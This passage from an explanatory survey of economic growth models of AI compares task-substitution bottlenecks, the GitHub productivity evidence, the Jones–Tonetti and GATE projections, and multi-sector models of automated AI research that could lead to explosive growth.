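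The lack of acceleration in productivity is stronger evidence, but mainly against an explosion that should already have begun. In Nordhaus's simulation, where machines improve by 10% a year, growth takes about 70 years to become explosive. Nordhaus also tests only for an explosion that occurs because σ is above 1. In Aghion and colleagues' model, σ is below 1, and capital's share can stay near a third for a long time while automation continues. If machines then took over the last human tasks, growth could accelerate even though capital's share had changed little beforehand.

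### Evidence from programming

Programming is a useful test because AI has improved some stages of the work much more than others. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier, when fewer people could use such tools. The table shows the changes 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted autocomplete, which suggests code as they type, or supervised agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches.

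| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a shared project) | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (versions published for use) | +10% | +20% |

The gains shrink towards the end of software development, where people still review the code and decide what to publish. With the effects of all the tools combined, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The figures for commits and projects include agents that work without supervision, but the figure for releases does not, because those agents could not publish software themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

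To explain this pattern, Demirer and colleagues modelled each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and further work, mostly by people. The model fits the autocomplete results best with σ at about 0.25. With their parameters, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% if nothing else changed, which is about as much as releases rose after developers adopted autocomplete. Supervised agents added 20%, more than the model allows for code alone, which suggests that they also helped with later stages. The estimate of σ is rough, though, because Demirer and colleagues assumed the same value at every stage and fitted it to a single tool.

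More software does not necessarily mean more useful software. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 in early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise, either on iPhones or in Google's stores for Android apps and Chrome browser extensions. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have had time to find them.

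The small rise in releases may not accurately measure AI's effect. The developers chose to adopt AI, so they may have been about to do more work anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by studying two non-AI tools. One had no lasting effect on commits, and the other raised them by 23%, much less than the AI agents did. Their data also exclude software that companies write for their own use. Code can take weeks or months to reach users (Quartz, 2026), so delays may explain part of the gap between the increase in code written and the increase in releases.

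Counting pull requests alone can overstate the gain in finished software. If a firm orders its developers to double their output with AI, they have a reason to split their work into more pull requests. Pull requests per developer may then double while releases rise much less, even if the extra code is as good as before. In Demirer and colleagues' data, pull requests rose by about 150% while releases rose by 30%.

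### Redesigning work around the scarce task

One reply to all these limits is that firms will not leave the scarce work as it is. If AI makes some workers unnecessary, those workers can help with whatever is holding up production. The formula for the largest possible gain assumes that they do nothing else. If every freed input moves into the remaining work and is just as productive there, the amount of that work rises by a factor of 1/(1−s), and the limit becomes:

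Y = (1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

For cognitive work, the possible gain then rises from 19% to 78% when σ is 0.3, and from 238% to 406% when σ is 0.75. These figures are on the high side, because an accountant may not make a good nurse or electrician, and the remaining work also needs machines and buildings.

Radiology is an example of work shifting within a job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones reports that there are now more of them and that they earn more. Jones argues that because radiologists do more than read scans, automating part of the job can make the rest more valuable. Demand for scans could also have grown for other reasons.

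Firms can also automate the scarce task itself. Programming agents have moved from writing code to preparing pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over the stages after that. If code no longer needed human review, for example, the limit on releases would become whatever work people still had to do, such as deciding which products to build.

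Such changes take time and money. Bontadini and colleagues cite work by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts on factories that install flexible machinery. Those factories also have to change jobs, suppliers, incentives and the flow of information, and each change works well only if the others are made too. Having to make these changes together slows redesign but does not prevent it.

Redesigning work so that freed inputs move to the remaining tasks matters more when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is low. If σ is 0.3 and no inputs move, AI would have to make tasks that account for 99.8% of all costs infinitely productive to raise output as much as a decade of 30% growth would. If all freed inputs move, 84% is enough. If σ is 0.75, the figures are 58% without movement and 48% with it. Extra investment or faster research would lower all four percentages. But if σ is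 as low as 0.3, automating all cognitive work would not be enough for a decade of 30% growth without a large contribution from one or both.

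## Two calibrated models that reach opposite answers: Jones–Tonetti and GATE

A growth forecast needs both a value for σ and an estimate of how fast machines will take over human tasks. Jones and Tonetti base their estimate on the history of automation in the United States and find that growth speeds up slowly. *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous; Epoch AI, 2025) starts instead from the computing power available to AI, and finds that growth can pass 20% a year long before AI can do everything people do. Both models include the Baumol effect, with σ below 1 between tasks.

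### What automation contributed in the past

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either machines or people can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Output doesn't change at the moment of a switch, because firms switch when the two options cost the same. The gain comes later, as the task then improves at the pace of machines instead of the pace of people. TFP growth therefore has two parts:

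TFP growth = b + s × m

Here m is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, and s is capital's share of income. The remainder, b, is the growth that would have occurred if machines had improved only as fast as people. In US private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and s averaged 0.35, which leaves b and m to estimate.

Jones and Tonetti work out b from the productivity of labour. As in Aghion and colleagues' model, automating x% of the remaining human tasks has the same effect as adding x/(1−σ)% more workers. With x at 1.7% a year and σ at 0.3, this is equivalent to about 2.4% more workers each year. But the productivity of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by only 2.3% a year. The difference, −0.1%, is b, so m must be about 3.6 percentage points for TFP to have grown by 1.2%.

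The calculation assumes that the tasks machines take over need at least as much labour as the average task that people still do. If they need more than the average, b is lower and m is higher. Jones and Tonetti base the assumption on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as inverting a matrix, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. With σ below 1, the share of income going to machines would have shrunk almost to zero, and further improvements would have added almost nothing. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared, so on this account past growth depended on machines spreading to new tasks.

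### ChatGPT as historian

The 1.7% figure is based on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used after considering hiring research assistants to search the historical literature. They asked it to list about 150 essential tasks in each sector that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated how far machines had taken over each task by various dates. In private business, the average rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

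Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic". In their January draft, they described it as the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the results could change once they improved it.

One reason for doubt is that a list of tasks from 1950 leaves out human work that has appeared since, such as repairing computers. Jones and Tonetti treat new technology as a better way to do old tasks, so a satellite-guided tractor is a new way to till the soil. But if some of the new work is a separate and essential task, people's share of tasks has fallen more slowly than the list implies.

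The table shows how the results for private business depend on σ and on the measured rate of automation.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible b (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Lowest possible m (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| Smallest share of TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not given |

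Halving the automation rate almost eliminates the central finding, because machines might then have improved by as little as 0.1 points a year more than people. In the software industry, they might even have improved by 1.0 point a year less. With a lead of 0.1 points, stopping automation in 1950 might have reduced TFP growth by no more than a few per cent. Because x and σ affect the result only through x/(1−σ), an error in one can offset or compound an error in the other. Slides from January, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), used a σ of 0.5. With that value, halving the automation rate still left machines improving at least 1.2 points a year faster than people, and automation still accounted for at least 45% of growth.

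### Two projections

To project growth, Jones and Tonetti assume the economy invests 20% of output and spends a further fixed share on research. Their r is one third, close to the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use. New ideas improve both machines and people, but machines improve much faster. As machines take over production tasks, they also take over research, so more automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation.

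The first projection assumes that AI continues the pattern seen in private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady 2% growth. Jones and Tonetti consider three possibilities for the distant future: people eventually lose every task, people always keep 3% of them, or their share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls towards 0.5% a year in the second, but the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

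The second projection assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Machines in that industry took over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Projected growth starts at 4.2% a year instead of 2%, exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Projected income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

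The feedback in each projection is summarised by D, the percentage by which income per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1%. Research spending is a fixed share of output, so growth explodes if D is above 1. D is 0.95 in the first projection and 2.06 in the second. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year if the population grew by 1% a year, but the transition is very slow because D is close to 1.

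The measured automation rate therefore matters for the future as well as the past. Jones and Tonetti give an approximate formula:

D = (0.5% + x/(1−σ)) ÷ 3%

The 0.5% is how fast they assume people improve at their tasks, and the 3% is the initial growth rate of total output. Halving x lowers D from about 1 to about 0.57 and reduces long-run growth in income per person from 19% a year to about 1.3%. Growth would fall less if the other sources of progress needed to explain the past also continued.

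### Why 40 years and not 23

The explosion in the second projection takes about 40 years, whereas the one-equation formula gives only about 23 if growth starts at 4.2% and Φ is 2.06. Most of this gap arises because D and Φ measure different things, though Jones and Tonetti attribute the delay to weak links, the tasks that still need people.

If Φ is 2.06, each 1% rise in output raises the growth rate by 1.06%. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a 1% rise in output funds 1% more research, but the ideas that made the rise possible also make further ideas harder to find. This reduces the gain by 1/D per cent, or about 0.49%, so the growth rate rises by only 0.51%. The matching value of Φ is about 1.51, which gives a wait of 46 years. The wait is 37 years if we start from growth in total output, which is about a percentage point higher because the population is growing. Weak links slow the explosion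 mainly by keeping D low, not by adding a separate delay of 17 years.

### Changes between drafts

The numbers have changed repeatedly. In the January version, D was 1.40, so growth eventually exploded even if it followed the historical pattern. Balsinde's summary of a February talk, in *Past Automation and Future*, put infinite income about two centuries away if machines eventually took over every task. In the March draft, D fell below 1, and growth no longer exploded in the case where people's share of tasks only approaches zero.

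The forecast for the next few decades changed much less. Income in 2060 was 19% above its previous trend in the January version, 13% in the March version and 15% in slides that Jones presented in May. In the faster projection, growth in 2040 rose from just under 10% in March to 13% in May. Jones and Tonetti also lowered σ from 0.5 to 0.3, and then to 0.2 in the version that the blog Bayesian Investor discusses.

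The predicted slow acceleration over the next few decades therefore changes less under these revisions than any claim about the very long run. But all the versions are calibrated to a similar history of automation, so their agreement doesn't independently check ChatGPT's estimate.

### Two replies

Replying to the January version, Coey argues that a model fitted to more than 40 years of data gives too little weight to what people have learned about AI in the past three to five years. Coey also points out that machines in this model either replace a person on a task or contribute nothing to it. AI may instead help an electrician or a nurse work faster without replacing them.

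If such help let people improve at their remaining tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5% during the early years of the first projection, D would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for growth to explode eventually. Coey has not modelled this effect, though, and concedes that extensions are much easier to propose than to model.

Coey's point about inventors concentrating on bottlenecks is weaker. Inventors have had reasons to do this throughout the period Jones and Tonetti study, so the measured automation rate already includes some of the effect. Leaving it out of the model biases the forecast only to the extent that AI makes inventors better at targeting bottlenecks.

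Bayesian Investor accepts more of the model but rejects its automation rate. The blog predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because AI learned to transfer skills between tasks about a decade ago and general-purpose robots should match typical workers around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of an effect.

The disagreement is clearest over tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for at least several decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. After that, growth would be limited by things like energy, and the value of σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter.

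The argument is consistent with the model, in which growth explodes once machines can do everything. But the blog's evidence comes mostly from cognitive work, such as the growing length of tasks AI can complete. For physical work, it cites two research projects on robot dexterity and argues that robots now mainly need ordinary hardware engineering, more data and more computing power. The blog also does not run Jones and Tonetti's model with its own assumptions, so the figure of 30% is a prediction of what the model would show.

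### How GATE turns computing power into growth

GATE includes the digital workers that Coey finds missing from Jones and Tonetti's model. Its main input is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Effective compute grows with more chips, better chips or better algorithms.

In *GATE*, AI can do only a small initial share of the tasks in human work until effective compute reaches a threshold. Above it, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task. For example, if AI can do 10% of tasks at the threshold and needs 100,000 times as much compute to do them all, each tenfold increase adds 18 points. *GATE* sets the initial share so that current spending on computing, as a share of world output, is the same in the model as in reality.

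Compute also determines how much of each task AI does. The number of digital workers on a task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute needed to match one person. Harder tasks need more compute per worker, but training a larger AI system can reduce that amount.

The model then combines human and digital labor across all tasks, with a substitution parameter of −0.65, or a σ of about 0.61. It combines that labor with machines and buildings, and optionally with a fixed input such as land, at a σ of 1. Higher output pays for more compute, which lets AI do more tasks and supplies more digital workers, and this raises output again. TFP stays constant, so all the acceleration comes from this loop and from ordinary investment.

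An imaginary planner, who knows how automation will proceed, chooses how much to spend on chips, research and other capital to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Expanding too quickly raises costs, but nothing else in the default version stops the planner from investing as much as future automation justifies.

### Rapid growth at 30% automation

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the default simulation can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Explosive growth requires AI to be able to do about 50–70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on GATE, expected rapid growth but were surprised by how early it began. Using a much lower σ usually didn't prevent it.

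A rough calculation shows how partial automation can have such a large effect. If AI supplies unlimited work on 30% of tasks and people move to the other 70%, a σ of 0.61 makes total labour input about 2.5 times as large. If labour receives two thirds of income, output rises by about 80% even before firms add other capital. Spread over three years, that rise amounts to growth of about 22% a year. At the 1.7% rate that Jones and Tonetti measure, AI would need 21 years to take over 30% of the remaining tasks, and the same rise in output would add about 3% a year.

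Potlogea and Ho regard the default results as far too aggressive. They consider it extremely unlikely, for example, that growth will reach 23% in 2027, as the simulation predicts. They therefore tested three frictions that Epoch AI had added to make the model more realistic:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of AI research, so investors count each dollar of research as if it were ten cents.
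- Investors think it equally likely that automation will stop at 30% of tasks or continue to 100%, and find out only as it proceeds.
- People who lose their task to AI cannot move to another, so the remaining human tasks gain no extra workers.

With all three, the economy grows 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

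The 12% is more informative than the eventual explosion. GATE assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every task, so automation never stops at 30%, even though investors in the model may fear that it will. The frictions can lower investment and growth along the way, but they don't represent a future in which people permanently keep some essential work. Jones and Tonetti include that case, and in their model it eventually ends the acceleration.

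The 12% also depends on σ. If people cannot move between tasks, unlimited AI work on 40% of tasks can raise total labour input by at most about 120% when σ is 0.61. At Jones and Tonetti's 0.3, the limit is about 25%. Preventing movement and lowering σ together would therefore be a much harder test than either change alone.

### Criticism of GATE from both directions

Potlogea and Ho name several omissions that could make GATE's projections too fast. The model leaves out the robots needed for manual work and the time firms need to adopt AI. It also assumes there is no market power, though AI companies with market power might supply fewer digital workers than the model's planner would choose. The technical paper adds that the data needed to train AI may be scarce or poor, and that new tasks may appear as AI takes over old ones.

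Other omissions could make GATE too slow. TFP never rises, and AI cannot automate research. The model also cannot represent a software intelligence explosion as people usually describe it, in which software can accelerate without an economic boom. In GATE, software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year.

Ryan, who reviewed GATE in *Comments from Ryan*, considers these last omissions decisive. Ryan thinks GATE explains better than earlier models how AI earns money that then pays for more chip factories. But Ryan argues that GATE in effect ignores AI that is much faster or better than people, including AI that might build chip factories more quickly. GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than Ryan's own median expectation. Ryan based the review on about three hours of reading and was unsure how the model handled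 some of these questions.

Potlogea and Ho see criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence, and argue against near certainty that explosive growth will or won't occur. However, omissions with opposite effects need not cancel out, because one could matter far more than the others. For example, if factories were the constraint, faster software progress would do little to speed up the building of robots.

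### Which assumptions drive the gap

The two models differ less about how much automation rapid growth requires than about how soon that automation will happen. Jones argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, while in GATE growth can pass 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks. But Jones and Tonetti's list includes tasks that machines already do, which made up 81% of it in 2023. GATE counts roughly the work that people still do, so its 30% is equivalent to machines going from 81% to about 87% of Jones and Tonetti's list.

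The workforce effect x/(1−σ), which assumes that people can move between tasks, helps to separate the speed of automation from σ.

| Remaining human tasks taken over each year | Workforce effect if σ = 0.3 | Workforce effect if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 6% | 11% |
| 12% (equivalent to 30% in three years) | 17% | 30% |

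GATE's default simulation must automate at roughly the pace in the bottom row, since it starts in 2025 and growth reaches 23% in 2027. Going from the top row's pace of automation to the bottom row's multiplies the effect by seven, while raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 multiplies it by only 1.8. The speed of automation therefore accounts for most of the gap. If people could not move between tasks, the multiplier for σ would rise to 3.6.

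Heavy investment is one reason automation is so fast in GATE. In the default simulation, the best level of AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho reason that AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, so even enormous spending could pay off if it led to full automation sooner. In Jones and Tonetti's model, investment in all kinds of capital stays at 20% of output however profitable AI becomes.

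Lower investment might delay automation only briefly, because automation in GATE depends on tenfold increases in compute. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, for example, having a tenth as much throughout would delay each stage by two years. Adding the first two frictions, which affect research and investors' beliefs, reduces initial AI investment by much less than tenfold, from 24% of world output to about 15%. The delay would be longer if lower investment also slowed the growth of compute.

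A larger difference is how readily compute turns into automation. In GATE, enough compute allows AI to do any task, and the planner uses AI wherever the benefit exceeds the cost. Many economists would question these assumptions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how quickly AI will progress. Someone could accept GATE's forecast of compute and still expect automation to be slow.

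Physical work is the most important example. GATE puts all tasks, including writing a contract and repairing a roof, on a single scale of difficulty, and compute alone determines how far along it AI can go. Suppose instead that AI took over all cognitive work, half of the total, within ten years, while people kept all physical work. With GATE's production function, a σ of 0.61 and free movement between tasks, output would grow by about 12% a year. With a σ of 0.3 and no movement, it would grow by about 2%. Changing either assumption alone gives about 7%.

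These figures leave out additional capital and other technological progress. Even if other capital kept pace with output, the highest figure would rise only to about 19%, so a decade of explosive growth would need either much more technological progress or machines that could also do a large part of physical work. In both models, whether machines can do that work depends on assumptions about automation. Jones and Tonetti project automation from records that end in 2023, when general-purpose robots had barely begun to affect the economy, and GATE assumes that enough compute will make it possible to automate physical work.

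## Models with several research sectors

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so a better chip and a better crop count as the same kind of progress. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues give AI software, computer hardware and general research separate equations. Progress in one field can then speed up progress in another, and ideas can get harder to find faster in some fields than in others.

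### Two sectors that help each other

With one research sector and a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as ideas get harder to find. A second sector can prevent this. Suppose each sector slows down as its own technology advances but speeds up as the other's does:

growth rate of A₁ = c₁ × A₂^e₁ ÷ A₁^β₁

growth rate of A₂ = c₂ × A₁^e₂ ÷ A₂^β₂

The exponents β measure diminishing returns, as before. The exponents e measure spillovers, meaning how much each sector gains from the other's progress. Growth accelerates without limit if e₁ × e₂ exceeds β₁ × β₂.

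Suppose both values of β are 1 and both values of e are 1.2. When both technologies double, diminishing returns halve each sector's growth rate, but spillovers multiply it by 2.3, so both sectors grow 15% faster. If e₁ is 2 and e₂ is 0.4, the average spillover is still 1.2, but the product is only 0.8 and growth fades. An average across sectors may therefore not be enough to tell whether growth explodes.

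AI creates spillovers of this kind because the same AI workers can do research in every sector. The effective number of AI workers depends on the number and quality of chips and the efficiency of the software, so progress in either chips or software adds workers who can improve both. Higher economic output also pays for more chips. Davidson and colleagues find that growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

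### Why chips differ from crops

The model's estimates of diminishing returns for hardware and for general research come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The paper's best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping it going now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

An 18-fold increase in research effort is only about four doublings. Chip density doubled roughly every two years, or about 21 times, between 1971 and 2014. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of density, which makes r about 5. The table gives estimates from a 2017 working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, with r calculated as 1/β.

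| Field | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 5 |
| Publicly traded US firms | 0.9–1.8 | 0.6–1.1 |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Corn, soybeans and wheat | 3.7–7.2 | 0.1–0.3 |

In the published version, β for the whole economy is 3.1, which gives the r of 0.32 that Davidson and colleagues use for general research.

Progress per researcher fell faster in chips (6.8% a year) than in the economy as a whole (5.3%). Bloom and colleagues' explanation is that chips are useful in almost every industry, so it was worth expanding chip research very quickly, and the larger number of researchers used up ideas faster. For a given amount of progress, though, the difficulty of finding new ideas rose much less in chips than elsewhere.

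The r of 5 could be too high. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that it is often unclear which research to count, because fields also benefit from work in neighbouring fields and from better equipment. If half of the progress in chips came from these sources, r for chip research itself would be about 2.5. Chip designers have also used better and better computers, so the historical estimate already includes some of the effect of better hardware on hardware research. Adding a feedback loop through AI workers may count part of that effect twice.

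### How much work AI must take over

Davidson and colleagues' calibrated condition for explosive growth is:

software share × 1 + hardware share × 5 + general research share × 0.53 + output share > 1

Each share is the fraction of people's tasks in that sector that AI has taken over. Output means the production of ordinary goods and services.

The coefficients come from the effects of a 1% rise in the effective number of AI workers. If AI does a tenth of the tasks in hardware research, research effort there rises by 0.1%, and chips eventually become 0.5% better. In software, where r is 1, the same share yields a gain of 0.1%. In general research, it raises technology by 0.032%. If labour receives about 60% of income, output then rises by about 0.053%, because higher output also pays for more machines and buildings. Automating a tenth of production raises output by 0.1% once other capital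 has caught up.

All these gains increase the effective number of AI workers, by making each chip do more or by paying for extra chips. If the gains add up to more than the original 1%, each round of the loop is larger than the last.

| Tasks that AI does | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8% in every sector | 0.60 | Steady growth |
| 13.3% in every sector | 1.00 | Threshold |
| 20% of hardware research only | 1.00 | Threshold |
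| 100% of software research only | 1.00 | Threshold |
| 100% of general research only | 0.53 | Steady growth |
| 60% of software and 10% of hardware research | 1.10 | Explosive growth |

In the last row, software would contribute 0.6 and hardware 0.5, so neither sector could cause an explosion alone.

Growth rises slowly at first as automation spreads, then very steeply. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that automating 8% of tasks everywhere doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and that automating another 5% makes growth explosive. It also reports that automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in the production of final goods. The condition above implies that it matters five times as much as automating a task in final goods production, and nine times as much as automating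 one in general research.

When AI takes over the same share of tasks in every sector, hardware supplies two thirds of the total, so the 13% threshold depends mainly on the estimate of r for hardware. Lowering that estimate from 5 to 2.5 raises the threshold to 20%. Lowering r for software from 1 to 0.83 barely changes the threshold, but at 0.83 software research can't cause an explosion on its own, even if AI does all of it.

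### A singularity within six years

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI automates all software research and 5% of tasks in every other sector. The sum is 1 + 0.05 × 6.53, or about 1.33, and the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

The simulation introduces automation all at once at the start, so the six years begin when AI can do all software research. If that happened in 2032, the same calculation would put the singularity around 2038. Progress could also speed up before full automation, as AI took over more of the research, but the simulation does not show how long it would take to reach full automation.

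With r at exactly 1 and a fixed stock of chips, fully automated software research would produce a constant rate of progress rather than an acceleration. The model passes the threshold for a singularity only because the other sectors add 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from a small amount of automation in chip research.

The software coefficient is also uncertain. Davidson and colleagues base their calibration partly on a study of algorithmic progress in language models, but research on other software can give lower values. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a chess engine that needed less and less computing power to play at the same level between 2013 and 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the resulting r as 0.83, with a 95% range of 0.53 to 1.12. In the six-year scenario, that range gives a sum from 0.86, which is too low for an explosion,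 to 1.45. Estimates for AI software are uncertain too.

Better statistics might not settle the matter. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming effort has no effect.

The simulated path also implies very high rates of investment. Recent trends illustrate the scale. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. Six more years at that pace would multiply it by about 1,250. Even if the price of computing halved every two and a half years, as in the trend Erdil and Besiroglu used, spending would have to rise more than 200-fold. If spending started at 0.5% of world output, it would end up above the world's current output. Faster hardware research would reduce the cost and a larger economy could afford more, but neither would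 help much in the first years.

Davidson and colleagues call the calculation illustrative and note that an explosion may take many decades when the sum is near the threshold. In the six-year scenario, halving r for hardware lowers the sum from 1.33 to 1.20, and also using the chess estimate for software lowers it to 1.03. Growth would still explode eventually, but a sum that close to 1 no longer supports a prediction that it will do so within a few years.

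### When people keep some of the work

The condition and the simulation both assume that σ between tasks is 1. Under that assumption, if AI does 5% of a sector's tasks, every thousandfold increase in AI workers raises the sector's total labour input by 41%, however many AI workers there already are. If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI workers can't raise it by more than 11%. In that case, the contribution from the other sectors would shrink as the number of AI workers grew, and the sum would fall from 1.33 back towards 1.

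Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The share of tasks left to people must shrink at least (1 − σ) times as fast as the ratio of AI to human labour grows. As with machines in Aghion and colleagues' model, adding AI workers makes each one less valuable unless AI also takes on new tasks.

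Suppose people still do 10% of tasks and σ is 0.5. Each time the ratio of AI to human labour quadruples, their share has to halve, first to 5% and then to 2.5%. After five quadruplings, there are about a thousand times as many AI workers per person as at the start, and people must do only about 0.3% of tasks. The table shows the required pace for other cases.

| Growth in AI labour relative to human labour | Required yearly fall in the human share if σ = 0.3 | Required yearly fall if σ = 0.61 |
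|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 6% | 4% |
| Doubling every year | 38% | 24% |
| Tenfold every year | 80% | 59% |

This rule applies once AI does most tasks. In a sector where AI does only a few tasks, its share has to grow quickly to keep the loop from weakening. With σ at 0.5 and AI starting at 5% of tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI workers per person would weaken the loop unless AI's share rose to about 34%. So the 5% in the six-year simulation would have to be the start of rapid automation across the economy.

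Past automation was far slower than this. Even in the computer industry, Jones and Tonetti measured a rate of only 4% a year. With σ at 0.3, automation at that rate keeps pace with AI labour growth of up to 6% a year.

The requirement for a singularity is even stricter. As AI labour grows at an ever faster rate, the human share must also shrink at an ever faster rate. Any constant pace of automation eventually becomes too slow, so progress in AI must also speed up automation.

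### The race inside AI research

Tadepalli's model has that property. Each improvement in AI reduces the share of AI research tasks that only people can do, so automation accelerates when AI progress does. The numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

To estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this trend with the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in the time horizon, and more computing power for the rest.

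Software improvements alone shrink the human-only share by about 69% a year. With σ at 0.61, the share needs to shrink by about 28% a year to keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Automation is 3.45 times as fast as required when both are measured as continuous rates. Davidson and colleagues' rule gives almost the same requirement, about 30% a year, because software improvements in Tadepalli's central estimate multiply AI labour by about 2.5 a year.

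The 95% range for the ratio is wide, from 0.60 to 8.22, and automation is fast enough in 85% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result is less sensitive to σ than most results about bottlenecks. Even with σ at 0, where no task can make up for a shortage of another, the central estimate is about 1.35 times the required rate.

An explosion requires both keeping ahead of the bottlenecks and making software efficient enough to supply AI workers for the newly automated tasks. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

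A larger doubt is whether the time horizon measures automation at all. The method assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI, and that 96 test tasks have the same spread of lengths as real research. Anthropic's figures for its own research and development imply slower automation. Between March and August 2026, the share of work that still needed closer human involvement fell from 99% to 74%, or by about 50% at an annual rate. If 46% of the progress again came from software, the human share would shrink by about 27% a year with chips held fixed, almost exactly the required pace. Five months at one company is thin evidence, and the work AI does may differ from the work it could do. Still, the comfortable margin in the central estimate seems to depend on how one measures automation.

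### Faster or slower

Treating research as one sector makes a model require too much automation before it predicts explosive growth. Without the software and hardware sectors, the calibrated condition would be general research share × 0.53 + output share > 1, and AI would have to take over 65% of tasks for growth to explode, instead of 13%. The threshold is higher because the single-sector version leaves out the improvements that make each AI worker cheaper. It also applies an average r of 0.32 to an economy in which chip research, on which AI workers depend, has an r of about 5. Even if the estimate for chips is double the true value, the threshold with the separate sectors is 20%.

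But the low threshold applies only if σ is 1. If σ is below 1, automating a fixed share of tasks below 100% cannot sustain an explosion, and the outcome depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks in each sector. Splitting research into sectors does not provide those rates, and Tadepalli's estimate covers only AI research. Jones and Tonetti's estimate of the automation rate in US private business, 1.7% a year, is enough to keep up with AI labour growth of only about 2–4% a year. If automation outside AI research stayed that slow, the feedback loops through hardware and output would weaken as the number of AI workers grew, and a lasting acceleration would have to come from software.

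## Models of automated AI research and their bottlenecks

Several models hold the number of chips fixed to test whether AI that improves AI software could cause a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps speeding up through better software alone. In the simplest model, research labour is the only input, and the result depends only on the returns to research (r). Later models add experiments, tasks that AI can't do and time spent waiting. Most of these additions slow the predicted progress, and some stop it from accelerating.

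### The one-input model

The model applies Jones's equation to AI, with the quality of AI software (A) as the technology. Once AI can do all the human researchers' work, research labour also includes AI researchers. Their number depends on the available chips and how efficiently the software runs.

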